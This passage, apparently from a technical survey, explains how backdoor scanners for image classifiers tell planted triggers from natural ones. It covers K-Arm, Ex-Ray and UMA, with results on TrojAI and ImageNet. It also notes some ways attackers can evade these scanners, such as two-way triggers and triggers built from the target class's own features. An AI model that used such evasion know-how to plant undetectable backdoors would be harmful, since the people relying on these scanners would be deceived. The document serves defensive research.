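| Isolate Trigger, first stage | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| Isolate Trigger, both stages | 99% | 99% | 83% |

Almost all of the method's performance came from the first stage, which needs no reference network. The improvement over Neural Cleanse was large for the smile and the stripes but small for the square. Sun and colleagues also planted four kinds of trigger in one PubFig network, and their method found 89% of the poisoned classes. They didn't compare it with FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF, so it isn't clear whether those methods would have missed these triggers.

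Sun and colleagues also report an accuracy of 99% for both face attacks, but this is the share of classes labelled correctly, and most classes are clean. Only one of PubFig's 83 classes was poisoned in this test, so a scanner that flagged nothing would be 98.8% accurate. The method also found triggers in clean networks, which is more worrying for a defender trying to decide whether a network has a backdoor. These triggers worked 81% of the time on MNIST, 74% on GTSRB and 90% on PubFig. Sun and colleagues consider them natural weaknesses worth repairing, but a scanner that treated them as evidence of tampering would raise a false alarm on all three clean networks.

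## Why do clean classifiers also have small triggers?

Sun and colleagues found natural triggers in clean networks. These are small changes that send most images to one label, even though nobody tampered with the network. Some false alarms come from testing many labels, but natural triggers are real weaknesses that would exist even if the scanner tested only one.

For example, Liu and colleagues recovered antler-like patterns from clean CIFAR-10 networks, and these patterns made the networks classify up to 80% of images as "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to treat antlers as strong evidence of a deer. Success rates this high were rare, and most of the 20 clean VGG networks stayed below 65%.

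Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks. Fifteen sorted faces into eight age groups, and the other fifteen sorted them by gender. Nobody knew whether any of them had a backdoor. The table shows how often the best trigger for each network worked on 1,000 test images.

| Task | Median network | Second-highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
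| Age | 26% | 57% | 88% |
| Gender | 71% | 83% | 86% |

The highest-scoring gender network labelled 85.9% of the images "female" when they carried its trigger. This is weak evidence of tampering, because other gender networks scored almost as high. Because there are only two labels, the network would probably have labelled many of the images "female" even without the trigger.

The age network, whose trigger led to the label "25–32", is harder to dismiss. Its score is far higher than those of the other fourteen networks, and its accuracy was 71.2%, against an average of 75.3% for the others. Liu and colleagues call it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". But a badly trained network biased towards one age group could produce the same score, and the researchers had no training records to check.

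### Similar classes and shortcuts in the data

Some natural triggers exist because two classes differ only in a small feature. In a clean network from round 4 of TrojAI, Shen and colleagues found a small pattern that made the network classify one traffic sign as another. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. They argue that such mistakes are inevitable and not the network's fault, which seems fair when the pattern makes the first sign look almost like the second.

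Other natural triggers come from shortcuts in the training data. A network learns features that go with a label, even if a person wouldn't consider them enough to identify the class. For example, a network that has learned to associate antlers with deer may classify a truck as a deer when an antler is pasted onto it.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, tested whether the training data is the main cause. They built triggers that worked on three clean CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, then tried them on other networks trained on the same data. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. The weakest, which changed the image's style for every class, worked about half the time on three of the other networks, compared with 10% for random guessing.

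The architecture and the training procedure mattered less. Triggers built on one family of architectures usually worked better within that family. Training with smaller batches lowered success rates by about 20%, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. The networks had evidently learned many of the same shortcuts from the same pictures.

### How common are natural triggers?

Tao and colleagues also searched 56 normally trained networks from the internet: 20 for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 for text and two for analysing computer code. They looked for natural counterparts of attacks that other researchers had designed. For image networks, they tried five or six random target labels for universal triggers and three to five pairs of classes for source-specific ones. They counted a trigger only if it changed the image no more than the corresponding planted trigger did.

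They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every network. The table shows their results for universal triggers on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Each network's figure is the highest success rate among the labels tested.

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch | 88% |
| Pattern and position computed from the image | 84% |
| Input-aware trigger | 58% |
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
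| Faint picture blended into the image | 86% |
| Colour filter | 68% |
| Slight warp | 32% |

These figures depend heavily on how large a change the researchers allowed. A picture that is half airplane may well deserve the label "airplane", so the 99.95% rate is little evidence of weaknesses in the network. Reporting the best label also gives higher rates than choosing a label in advance would. The low rate for warps suggests that ordinary training rarely makes a network respond strongly to them.

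However, some of the patches were very small. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one clean VGG16 network give the same label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues compared it with covered 4.6%. A scanner that looks for unusually small triggers would be more likely to flag the clean network than the backdoored one.

Existing scanners found only some of these triggers. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53 and the mask-free search 65, all of them patches. Natural triggers also help explain the false alarms of methods such as UNICORN, because a search that allows more kinds of change can find more natural triggers as well as more kinds of planted ones.

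False alarms were just as common in the TrojAI competition. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) ran ABS on the 552 clean training networks from round 2. It flagged 218 of them when searching for patches and 293 when searching for colour filters. They had allowed fairly large triggers so that ABS would miss few backdoors, which also increased false alarms.

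### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images but keeps their correct labels. This should push the classes further apart, so that a trigger has to be larger to move images between them. The TrojAI organizers introduced adversarial training in round 3 because natural triggers had caused most teams so much trouble in round 2.

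It helped, but false alarms remained common. With the same limit on trigger size, ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2. But it needed a larger limit to find most of the planted triggers, and with that limit its patch search still flagged 208 of 504 clean networks. False alarms became more common again in round 4, when teams received only two to five clean images per class instead of 10 to 20.

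Tao and colleagues tested five ResNet50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different values of $\epsilon$, the maximum L2 size of the changes used in training. At small values of $\epsilon$, natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time. At $\epsilon = 5$, the search needed a patch larger than the permitted size, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained one.

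Changes to an image's style gave less consistent results. They succeeded 20% of the time at $\epsilon = 1$ but 60% at $\epsilon = 3$, so stronger adversarial training didn't always give more protection. Adversarial training limits the effect of small changes to pixel values, but a colour filter can change many pixels by a large amount.

### Comparing the two directions

K-Arm uses a symmetry check to separate natural triggers from planted ones. If the network's features for cats and dogs differ only slightly, a small change should be enough to turn cats into dogs or dogs into cats. A source-specific backdoor from stop signs to speed-limit signs creates a shortcut in only one direction, so turning speed-limit signs into stop signs should take a larger change.

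Let $s_{ij}$ be the size of the smallest trigger found so far that gives images of class $i$ the label $j$, and let $v_{ij}$ be the average rate at which this size has changed since the search found its first working trigger. K-Arm scores the pair by

$$R_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij} + \beta/s_{ij}}{v_{ji} + \beta/s_{ji}}, \qquad \beta = 10^5.$$

Once both searches have slowed, the rates have little effect on the score, which is close to $s_{ji}/s_{ij}$. A trigger of 20 pixels with a reverse trigger of 80 would score about 4, and two triggers of similar size would score about 1. K-Arm prioritizes pairs with high scores.

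Liu and colleagues' Ex-Ray paper, which introduced symmetric feature differencing, reports trigger sizes for every pair of classes in two CIFAR-10 networks. The paper didn't use K-Arm, but the sizes show the kind of data such a check relies on.

| Network | Change of label | Trigger size | Size in reverse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat → dog | 24 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Clean | horse → deer | 38 | 52 | 1.4 |
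| Backdoored | car → airplane (planted) | 21 | 48 | 2.3 |
| Backdoored | frog → bird (not planted) | 23 | 54 | 2.3 |

The planted backdoor is less symmetric than the natural cat-and-dog trigger, as expected. But frogs and birds in the same backdoored network are as asymmetric as the planted pair, although nobody planted a backdoor between them. Natural triggers can be asymmetric because adding a feature is sometimes easier than removing it. One fixed patch can add antlers to every horse, but it can't cover the antlers of every deer, because their position varies from image to image.

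The check still improved detection considerably in TrojAI. The next table compares K-Arm with and without the check on training networks that were either clean or had patch triggers. Both versions first discarded unpromising labels to save time.

| TrojAI round | ROC-AUC without check | ROC-AUC with check | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 141 → 341 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 166 → 291 |
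| 4 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 111 → 204 |

The check gained 10 to 13 points but roughly doubled the scanning time, because K-Arm also has to search in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues apply it only to source-specific triggers because they think universal triggers are rarely confused with natural features. Tao and colleagues found universal triggers that suggest this confusion isn't rare on ordinary photographs.

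The check could also miss real backdoors. If an attacker plants one trigger from class $i$ to class $j$ and another from $j$ to $i$, both directions will be easy and the ratio will be close to 1. A backdoor between two classes that already look alike could pass for the same reason.

### Which features does the trigger use?

Ex-Ray instead checks whether the recovered trigger works through the features inside the network that already distinguish the two classes. A trigger that turns horses into deer by activating the network's antler detector is probably natural, while one that activates features real deer don't activate is probably planted.

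To find the distinguishing features, Ex-Ray swaps activations between images. As before, $A$ computes the inner activations and $B$ turns them into a label. For an image $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$, the method looks for the smallest mask $M$ such that

$$B\big(M\odot A(x_V) + (1-M)\odot A(x_T)\big) = V,$$
$$B\big(M\odot A(x_T) + (1-M)\odot A(x_V)\big) = T.$$

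Swapping the selected activations must therefore swap the labels. Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes and another, $M_2$, from source images with and without the recovered trigger. As in Neural Cleanse, mask values can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network has three inner neurons that respond to manes, antlers and yellow squares, respectively. The score for "horse" is the mane neuron's activation, and the score for "deer" is the sum of the other two activations.

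| Image | Mane | Antlers | Yellow square | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | 0 | 0 | horse |
| Deer | 1 | 5 | 0 | deer |
| Horse with antler-like pattern | 4 | 6 | 0 | deer |
| Horse with yellow square | 4 | 0 | 7 | deer |

Swapping only the antler activations of the clean horse and the clean deer exchanges their labels. The horse then scores 4 for "horse" and 5 for "deer", while the deer scores 1 for "horse" and 0 for "deer". Swapping only the mane activations changes neither label, so $M_1 = (0,1,0)$.

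For the antler-like pattern, $M_2$ is also $(0,1,0)$, and Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. For the yellow square, $M_2$ is $(0,0,1)$. The masks do not overlap, so Ex-Ray treats this trigger as planted.

Real masks seldom match so neatly. Ex-Ray accepts a trigger as natural if

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > 0.8 \times \min\Big(\sum M_1,\; \sum M_2\Big).$$

It also accepts the trigger if the two masks are interchangeable. Swapping the activations selected by $M_1$ must exchange the labels of clean and triggered source images at least 80% of the time, and swapping those selected by $M_2$ must do the same for clean images of the two classes. The network passes if all its recovered triggers are natural.

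Both swaps are necessary because a trigger can work by hiding the source class. A pattern that covers a horse's mane might make the network choose "deer" without adding antlers. In one clean TrojAI network, masks that met only one of the two conditions shared only one entry, so the natural trigger looked planted. Masks that met both overlapped much more.

Liu and colleagues applied Ex-Ray to the triggers that ABS recovered from the TrojAI training networks. Each cell shows the result before and after.

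| Round and trigger | Clean networks flagged | Backdoors detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, patch | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 71% → 88% |
| 2, filter | 293 → 32 of 552 | 260 → 204 of 276 | 63% → 87% |
| 3, patch | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 70% → 87% |
| 3, filter | 334 → 39 of 504 | 213 → 149 of 252 | 53% → 81% |
| 4, patch | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 44% → 86% |
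| 4, filter | 376 → 46 of 504 | 331 → 242 of 361 | 53% → 81% |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms but also discarded 15% to 30% of the correct detections. Because most of the networks were clean, labeling every network clean would have been 78% accurate for patches in round 4. ABS alone was 44% accurate, and ABS with Ex-Ray was 86% accurate.

Simpler tests also removed many false alarms. On the round 2 patches, comparing the overall distance between triggered images and real target images gave 78% accuracy, and swapping in only one direction gave 82% or 83%. Ex-Ray's 88% is better, but these simpler checks of the trigger's features achieve much of the same improvement over ABS.

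Ex-Ray can miss a backdoor when the attacker makes the trigger from the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues tested this using pieces of a dog picture as the trigger and "dog" as the target label. ABS and Ex-Ray together detected all ten backdoored networks when the pieces were 80 or 120 pixels, but only half when they were 200 pixels. However, the 200-pixel piece already made clean networks label 70% of images "dog", so the attacker gained little by planting a backdoor.

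Ex-Ray also can't help if the scanner that runs before it finds no trigger. Liu and colleagues recommend setting that scanner to miss as few backdoors as possible and using Ex-Ray to filter out the false alarms.

### Removing the target class before the search

Class subspace orthogonalization uses a penalty to keep the search away from natural features such as an airplane's wing. Unlearning-based model ablation (*UMA*; Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) instead retrains a copy of the network for each label $k$ until the copy no longer recognizes that class, then searches the copy for a trigger.

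The retraining has to remove the wing but leave any backdoor intact. Writing $z$ for the original network's logits and $z'$ and $f'$ for the copy's logits and output, it minimizes

$$\sum_{x\in D_k}\big|z'_k(x)-\bar z_k\big| \;+\; \sum_{x\notin D_k}\ell\big(y,f'(x)\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{x\notin D_k}\big\|z'(x)-z(x)\big\|.$$

$D_k$ is the set of clean images of class $k$, and $\bar z_k$ is the average logit that images of other classes receive for label $k$. The first term pushes the network to give airplane images no higher a logit for "airplane" than images of other classes get on average. The other two terms keep the network accurate on the remaining classes and keep its logits for them close to their original values. The method also freezes the first 40% to 50% of the layers, which limits damage to the backdoor.

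The network doesn't forget the class completely, so the search can still find traces of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a rough second network from scratch on the defender's clean images and test the recovered trigger on it. They discard the trigger if it works on 30% or more of the images. A natural trigger should work on the second network because both networks learned it from the same kind of images, as Tao and colleagues' experiments suggest, while a planted one should fail.

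The table shows the effect of each of the two steps separately on CIFAR-10. It averages the results for five attacks, each with 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks.

| Method | Clean networks flagged | Backdoors missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 24% | 45% | 65% |
| With forgetting | 24% | 8% | 84% |
| With forgetting and transfer test | 6% | 15% | 89% |

Forgetting the target class did not affect false alarms but greatly reduced missed backdoors. The transfer test removed most false alarms but brought back some misses. The miss rate rose most for triggers that combine ordinary objects, from 4% to 28%. Those triggers contain real features, so they can work on a clean network too.

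Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on 1,000 networks from a 2022 competition whose organizers had trained backdoored networks to stay close to clean ones. The method was 86.6% accurate on average. ABS with Ex-Ray missed 87% of the backdoors on MNIST and all of them on the other three datasets. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the backdoors were spread over many neurons, so ABS found no good trigger for Ex-Ray to examine.

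The method needs more clean data than K-Arm or Ex-Ray. Zhao and colleagues train the rough network on a clean test set, while Ex-Ray can work with about ten images per class. With too few images, the rough network may not learn the natural features, and natural triggers would then fail the transfer test and be mistaken for planted ones.

### Is there a difference to find?

All these tests assume something about how planted triggers behave. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without structural information about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in it, so no method can detect backdoors in general.

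Suppose a wildlife photographer's yellow logo appears on many of the deer pictures in a training set and on no other pictures. A network trained on them may label any picture with the logo as "deer". An attacker who wanted this backdoor could have added the same logo to the same pictures. Although the logo would have been added for different reasons, the two training sets would be identical, and training on them with the same settings and random seed would produce identical networks.

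Khaddaj and colleagues' argument concerns defenders who search the training data for poisoned examples. Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, the researchers derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees. A defender who has only the finished network has even less information. Scanners that search for the smallest trigger rely on a similar assumption, which fails when a natural feature such as antlers is stronger than the attacker's patch.

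This argument implies that no test works for every possible backdoor, but a test could still work for the backdoors attackers usually plant. A coloured polygon on a traffic sign has little in common with the sign's symbol, so Ex-Ray could remove most false alarms in TrojAI while keeping at least 70% of the correct detections.

Planted and natural weaknesses can also differ in who can use them. Anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* points out, but only the key holder can use a backdoor based on digital signatures. This difference may not help a defender, who doesn't have the key.

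Tao and colleagues consider a trigger's origin largely irrelevant. They define a backdoor vulnerability by what the trigger does, much as a software vulnerability is a defect whether a programmer added it deliberately or by mistake. An attacker with a copy of a clean network and a few sample images can search for a natural trigger and use it without poisoning anything. This argument is strong for someone deciding whether to put the network in a car, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier is trustworthy, because the supplier of a clean network with a natural trigger has done nothing malicious.

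A trigger's origin also affects how well retraining can repair the network. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to ignore their recovered triggers, under the same retraining limits. The average size of the planted triggers rose from 19 to 97, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.4%. Natural triggers grew only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell further, from 88.7% to 85.9%. Removing a planted trigger does little harm to the network, but a natural trigger may use features that the network relies on to recognize the class.

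Tao and colleagues had more success against patches by generating new natural triggers throughout retraining. On one CIFAR-10 network, the success rate of patches fell from 95% to 27%, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers made from half of another image still worked every time. Liu and colleagues recommend repairing planted backdoors first, since natural ones are harder to remove and every network probably has some.

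## How does K-Arm cut the cost of testing every label and label pair?

The symmetry check roughly doubles K-Arm's scanning time, which is practical only because K-Arm skips most of the work that an exhaustive scanner does. For a network with $N$ labels, an exhaustive scanner runs $N$ searches for universal backdoors and $N(N-1)$ for source-specific ones, or $N^2$ in total. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, that is a million searches.

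### What an exhaustive search costs

Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label on YouTube Face, using one graphics processor (GPU). For larger networks, such as the two Trojan networks based on VGG-Face, they put a full scan at up to 17 days. Shen and colleagues measured 221,000 seconds per ImageNet network for Neural Cleanse. The estimates in the last column of the table assume that each pair takes as long as one label.

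| Network | Labels | Time per label | All labels | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 14.6 seconds | 5.2 hours | 9 months |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.7 minutes | 61 hours | 7 years |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 9 minutes | 17 days | 122 years |

The estimate is probably too high, because a search for one pair may run faster when it needs images from only one class. Even so, Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse spent two weeks on a single ImageNet network and could not finish testing the label pairs.

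Smaller networks also take too long to test. A TrojAI network with 25 labels requires 625 searches. Neural Cleanse averaged more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per network in rounds 2 to 4, but the competition allowed ten minutes.

The searches don't depend on each other, so a defender with ten GPUs can finish in a tenth of the time, but the total computation stays the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could let source-specific scanning use only $\log N$ times as much computation as universal scanning, instead of $N$ times as much. For 1,000 labels, that would be a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000. They left evaluating this algorithm to future work.

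Newer searches still spend time on each label. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a scanner that uses simulated annealing, a form of random trial and error, took up to 66 seconds per label on small images. Xu and colleagues, who developed BAN, found that FeatureRE took more than two hours for one class of a 200-class ImageNet network, which implies more than 400 hours for a full scan.

### Stopping most searches early

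Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough trigger within its first few iterations and then refines it. They therefore stop all the searches early, rank the labels by the size of their rough triggers, and finish the searches for only the most promising labels.

On YouTube Face, K-Arm lists the 100 labels with the smallest triggers after each iteration and counts how many were also on the previous list. It stops the searches once this overlap has been above 50 for ten iterations in a row. After ten iterations, about 80 of the 100 labels stayed the same each time.

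They then finish the search for the top 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random. They include the random labels because the outlier test's anomaly index compares each trigger with a typical one, and the top 100 labels have unusually small triggers.

The first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44, for a total of 1.3 hours, compared with 5.2 for the full scan. The target label's anomaly index barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.92, and the number of clean labels flagged fell from 23 to 9. However, the first stage still covers every label, so its running time grows with $N$.

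### Why the target label can start behind

Early stopping works only if the target label is near the top of the list when the searches stop. The target label met this condition on YouTube Face, where the list could hold 100 labels, but TrojAI networks are less predictable.

Shen and colleagues took 100 backdoored networks from each of the first four training sets and tracked the target label's rank. After two short rounds of optimization for every label or pair, the target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of networks. With further optimization, that share rose to about 90%.

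*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* compares two of these networks. In one, the target label had the smallest trigger after the first round. In the other, the target label's trigger was larger than those of many other labels until round 5, and became the smallest only later. The size of an unfinished trigger is only an upper limit on the smallest change that the label needs, and a search that starts badly can take a while to get near that minimum.

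Running the first stage for longer would help, but the four training sets needed different numbers of rounds, and the defender doesn't know the right number in advance. Twenty rounds would also be too slow, because they would require hundreds of passes through the clean images for every label and pair.

### Labels as slot machines

K-Arm keeps every label under consideration but spends most of its time on the ones that look promising. Shen and colleagues based it on the multi-armed bandit, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money on bad ones.

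K-Arm treats each possible backdoor, universal or source-specific, as an arm. Playing an arm means running one round of the Neural Cleanse search for that backdoor's trigger. The round ends when the search finds a trigger that works on at least 99% of the images and is smaller than the arm's previous one, or after ten passes through the images without finding one.

K-Arm starts with a warm-up of two rounds for every arm. After that, it plays one arm at a time, which it chooses as follows:

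1. Draw a random number $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. If $s$ is greater than $\epsilon = 0.3$, play the arm with the highest score.
3. Otherwise, play an arm chosen at random from all of them.

K-Arm chooses arms with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which makes some choices at random so that an arm with a poor score can still improve. It stops when it finds a small enough trigger or reaches its time limit.

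The score combines how fast an arm's trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now. Let $s_1(l)$ be the size of the first working trigger for arm $l$, $s(l)$ its current size, and $T(l)$ the time spent on it so far. The score is

$$A(l) = \frac{s_1(l) - s(l)}{T(l)} + \frac{\beta}{s(l)}, \qquad \beta = 10^5.$$

The formula printed in the paper has the first numerator reversed, as $s(l) - s_1(l)$. This is negative when a trigger has shrunk, so the arms whose triggers shrink fastest would get the lowest scores. It is almost certainly a misprint, because Shen and colleagues call the term a reduction rate and write that a label is promising if its trigger keeps shrinking well. The TrojAI final report describes the score the same way.

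Early on, triggers are large, so $\beta/s(l)$ is small and the reduction rate has more influence on the score. Later, the reduction slows even for the target label, and the score depends mostly on trigger size, with smaller triggers scoring higher. The exact balance doesn't seem to matter much, since accuracy on 40 networks from round 2 was stable for values of $\beta$ from 100 to a million.

### An example with three labels

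Suppose a traffic-sign network has three labels and a universal backdoor with the target label "speed limit", and each round takes ten seconds. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the arms for source-specific backdoors. The first warm-up round finds triggers of size 2,500 for "stop", 4,000 for "yield" and 6,000 for "speed limit". The second reduces these sizes to 2,000, 3,200 and 4,000.

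The target label still has the largest trigger, but it has shrunk fastest. Its score is

$$\frac{6{,}000-4{,}000}{20} + \frac{100{,}000}{4{,}000} = 100 + 25 = 125,$$

compared with $25 + 50 = 75$ for "stop". The table shows the size of each trigger after each further round, with its score in brackets.

| Round | Draw | Label searched | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | – | all three | 2,000 (75) | 3,200 (71) | 4,000 (125) |
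| 1 | 0.62 | speed limit | 2,000 (75) | 3,200 (71) | 2,400 (162) |
| 2 | 0.15 | yield, at random | 2,000 (75) | 2,900 (71) | 2,400 (162) |
| 3 | 0.81 | speed limit | 2,000 (75) | 2,900 (71) | 1,000 (225) |
| 4 | 0.44 | speed limit | 2,000 (75) | 2,900 (71) | 400 (362) |
| 5 | 0.93 | speed limit | 2,000 (75) | 2,900 (71) | 250 (496) |

The trigger for "speed limit" becomes smaller than the one for "yield" in the first round and the one for "stop" in the third. After the fifth round, its size is below 300, the threshold K-Arm uses for TrojAI networks, so K-Arm flags the network and stops. A scanner that kept only the label with the smallest trigger after the warm-up would have finished the search for "stop" and dropped "speed limit", the actual target.

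With the sign printed in the paper's formula, the scores after the warm-up would be 25 for "stop", −9 for "yield" and −75 for "speed limit". K-Arm would then continue with "stop" and return to the target label only by chance.

### How much time scheduling can save

Shen and colleagues estimate the expected time to find the target's trigger. Let $K$ be the number of arms, $t$ the time per round, $R$ the number of rounds that the target arm needs, and $p$ the probability that it has the highest score at any given step. K-Arm then plays the target arm with probability $(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon/K$ at each step after the warm-up, so the expected time is

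$$2Kt + \frac{(R-2)\,t}{(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon/K}.$$

The first term is the warm-up. An exhaustive scan takes $KRt$. If $R = 50$, the figure that Shen and colleagues give for round 1 of TrojAI, and we assume that $p$ is 0.5, K-Arm needs about 127 rounds for five arms instead of 250. For 1,000 arms, it needs about 2,140 rounds, including 2,000 for warm-up, instead of 50,000.

However well the score works, K-Arm has to play every arm twice during warm-up, so it can be at most $R/2$, or 25, times as fast as an exhaustive scan. For all the label pairs of ImageNet, the warm-up alone would take about two million rounds.

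The formula also applies only to backdoored networks. A clean network has no target arm, so K-Arm searches until it runs out of time, unless it finds a small natural trigger and wrongly reports a backdoor.

### Dropping labels before the search

To shorten the warm-up, K-Arm first discards labels that don't look like targets, using only the network's outputs on clean images. This pre-screening works because the attacker stamps the trigger on images of many classes and relabels them all with the target label. Those images still show cats, trucks and ships, so the network also learns to weakly associate the target label with the ordinary features of those classes. On clean images, the target label's logit therefore tends to be higher than those of most other wrong labels, though not the highest overall.

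For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps a label if its logit ranks in the top 25% of all labels on at least 65% of the clean images. For source-specific backdoors, it keeps a pair if the target label's logit ranks in the top 25% on at least 90% of the source class's images. The stricter rule makes sense because a source-specific attacker relabels images from only one or a few classes, which should concentrate the side effect in those classes.

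For pre-screening, the defender only has to run each clean image through the network once, which takes almost no compute compared with a search. On ImageNet, this reduced the 1,000 universal arms to about 20.

Pre-screening sometimes discards the right arm. In one backdoored network from round 4, it kept 13 of 342 pairs, but not the planted one. The target label's logit was in the top 25% on only 60% of the source images, which was too few to keep the pair, so K-Arm never searched it and judged the network clean. In tests on 40 backdoored networks, narrowing the logit cutoff to the top 15% lost some target labels, while widening it to the top 35% kept more of them but increased the scanning time. Changing the share of images on which a label must meet the cutoff made less difference.

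### Results on TrojAI networks

Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with other scanners on 3,231 networks from the first four TrojAI training sets, leaving out networks with filter triggers because some of the scanners can't handle them. "Pre-selection" is Neural Cleanse with early stopping, which finished the search for three of the five labels in round 1 and for the top 20% of labels or pairs in later rounds. DLTND is another optimization-based scanner. Each cell shows the ROC-AUC, with the average seconds per network in brackets.

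| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 (624) | – (over 30,000) | – (over 30,000) | – (over 30,000) |
| Pre-selection | 0.72 (508) | 0.54 (3,708) | 0.61 (3,483) | 0.55 (3,210) |
| ABS | 0.70 (543) | 0.57 (1,527) | 0.56 (1,435) | 0.55 (525) |
| TABOR | 0.81 (1,142) | 0.59 (over 32,000) | 0.57 (over 30,000) | 0.55 (over 35,000) |
| DLTND | 0.86 (1,110) | 0.62 (over 26,000) | 0.61 (over 29,000) | 0.64 (over 31,000) |
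| K-Arm, scheduling only | 0.90 (276) | 0.77 (1,957) | 0.80 (1,740) | 0.81 (1,624) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 0.76 (141) | 0.80 (166) | 0.79 (111) |
| K-Arm with symmetry check too | – | 0.89 (341) | 0.91 (291) | 0.89 (204) |

Pre-screening made K-Arm about ten times as fast and lowered ROC-AUC by at most 0.02. Adding the symmetry check then raised ROC-AUC but lost some of that speedup.

More surprisingly, scheduling alone also made K-Arm more accurate than the exhaustive scanners. In round 1, K-Arm scored 0.90 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.73, although both use essentially the same search. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive scanner searches clean labels just as thoroughly, and so shrinks many of their triggers until these "natural" triggers look like planted ones. K-Arm abandons most clean labels while their triggers are still large. Pre-selection did badly partly because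 it dropped the right label, but natural triggers must also account for many of the errors, since TABOR and DLTND drop no labels and still scored at most 0.09 above pre-selection from round 2 on.

K-Arm had some advantage in this comparison, because Shen and colleagues had tried different size thresholds and other settings on 40 round 2 networks. Thresholds between 300 and 500 gave about 91% accuracy, while lower ones missed many backdoors. According to the documentation for the published code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, other types of networks may need different settings. But K-Arm also did well on TrojAI's hidden test sets, so tuning can't explain most of its lead.

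Other researchers' tests have not always shown K-Arm's speed advantage. *TEN-GUARD* (2024), which proposes a competing scanner, reports each method's total time on four collections of networks.

| Collection | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,346 seconds | 1,463 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,745 seconds | 1,696 seconds |
| TrojAI, first collection | 2,117 seconds | 2,157 seconds |
| TrojAI, second collection | 2,256 seconds | 2,235 seconds |

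With ten labels, an exhaustive scan for universal backdoors takes only ten searches, so K-Arm can't save much. K-Arm may also have run for its full time limit on clean networks. It is mainly useful when there are many labels or when the defender has to search label pairs.

### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests had the most labels and very few networks. One set contained seven networks with universal backdoors and seven clean ones, and the other contained six with source-specific backdoors and seven clean ones. The table again gives the ROC-AUC, with seconds per network in brackets.

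| Scanner | Universal | Source-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.82 (221,000) | unfinished |
| Pre-selection | 0.74 (43,000) | 0.62 (171,000) |
| ABS | 1.00 (4,900) | 1.00 (389,000) |
| K-Arm, scheduling only | 0.92 (19,000) | 0.93 (86,000) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 1.00 (224) | 0.93 (2,000) |
| K-Arm with symmetry check too | – | 1.00 (4,000) |

For universal backdoors, the time fell from 61 hours to under four minutes, a factor of almost 1,000. Scheduling made the search about 12 times faster, within the ceiling of 25, and pre-screening made it another 85 times faster. Pre-screening also raised the score, presumably because it removed clean labels with small natural triggers before K-Arm could find those triggers.

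For source-specific backdoors, the complete method took a little over an hour per network. ABS was just as accurate in both tests but took about 20 times as long for universal backdoors and almost 100 times as long for source-specific ones.

### Backdoors without a small fixed trigger

Shen and colleagues also tested K-Arm on the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, in which every image has its own trigger. They used four backdoored and four clean networks for each dataset, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. K-Arm detected all eight backdoored networks and raised no false alarms.

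Pre-screening alone identified the target label in this test, because that label's logit was in the top 25% on at least 70% of clean images and no other label's was. The test therefore produced a target label but no trigger. In the two networks that Shen and colleagues plotted, the target label's share of images was 35% larger than the next highest. The test used a cutoff of 70% instead of the usual 65%, and 16 networks are too few to show how often the rule would fail. K-Arm found only two of 20 backdoors when the FeatureRE team tested it on the same kind of attack.

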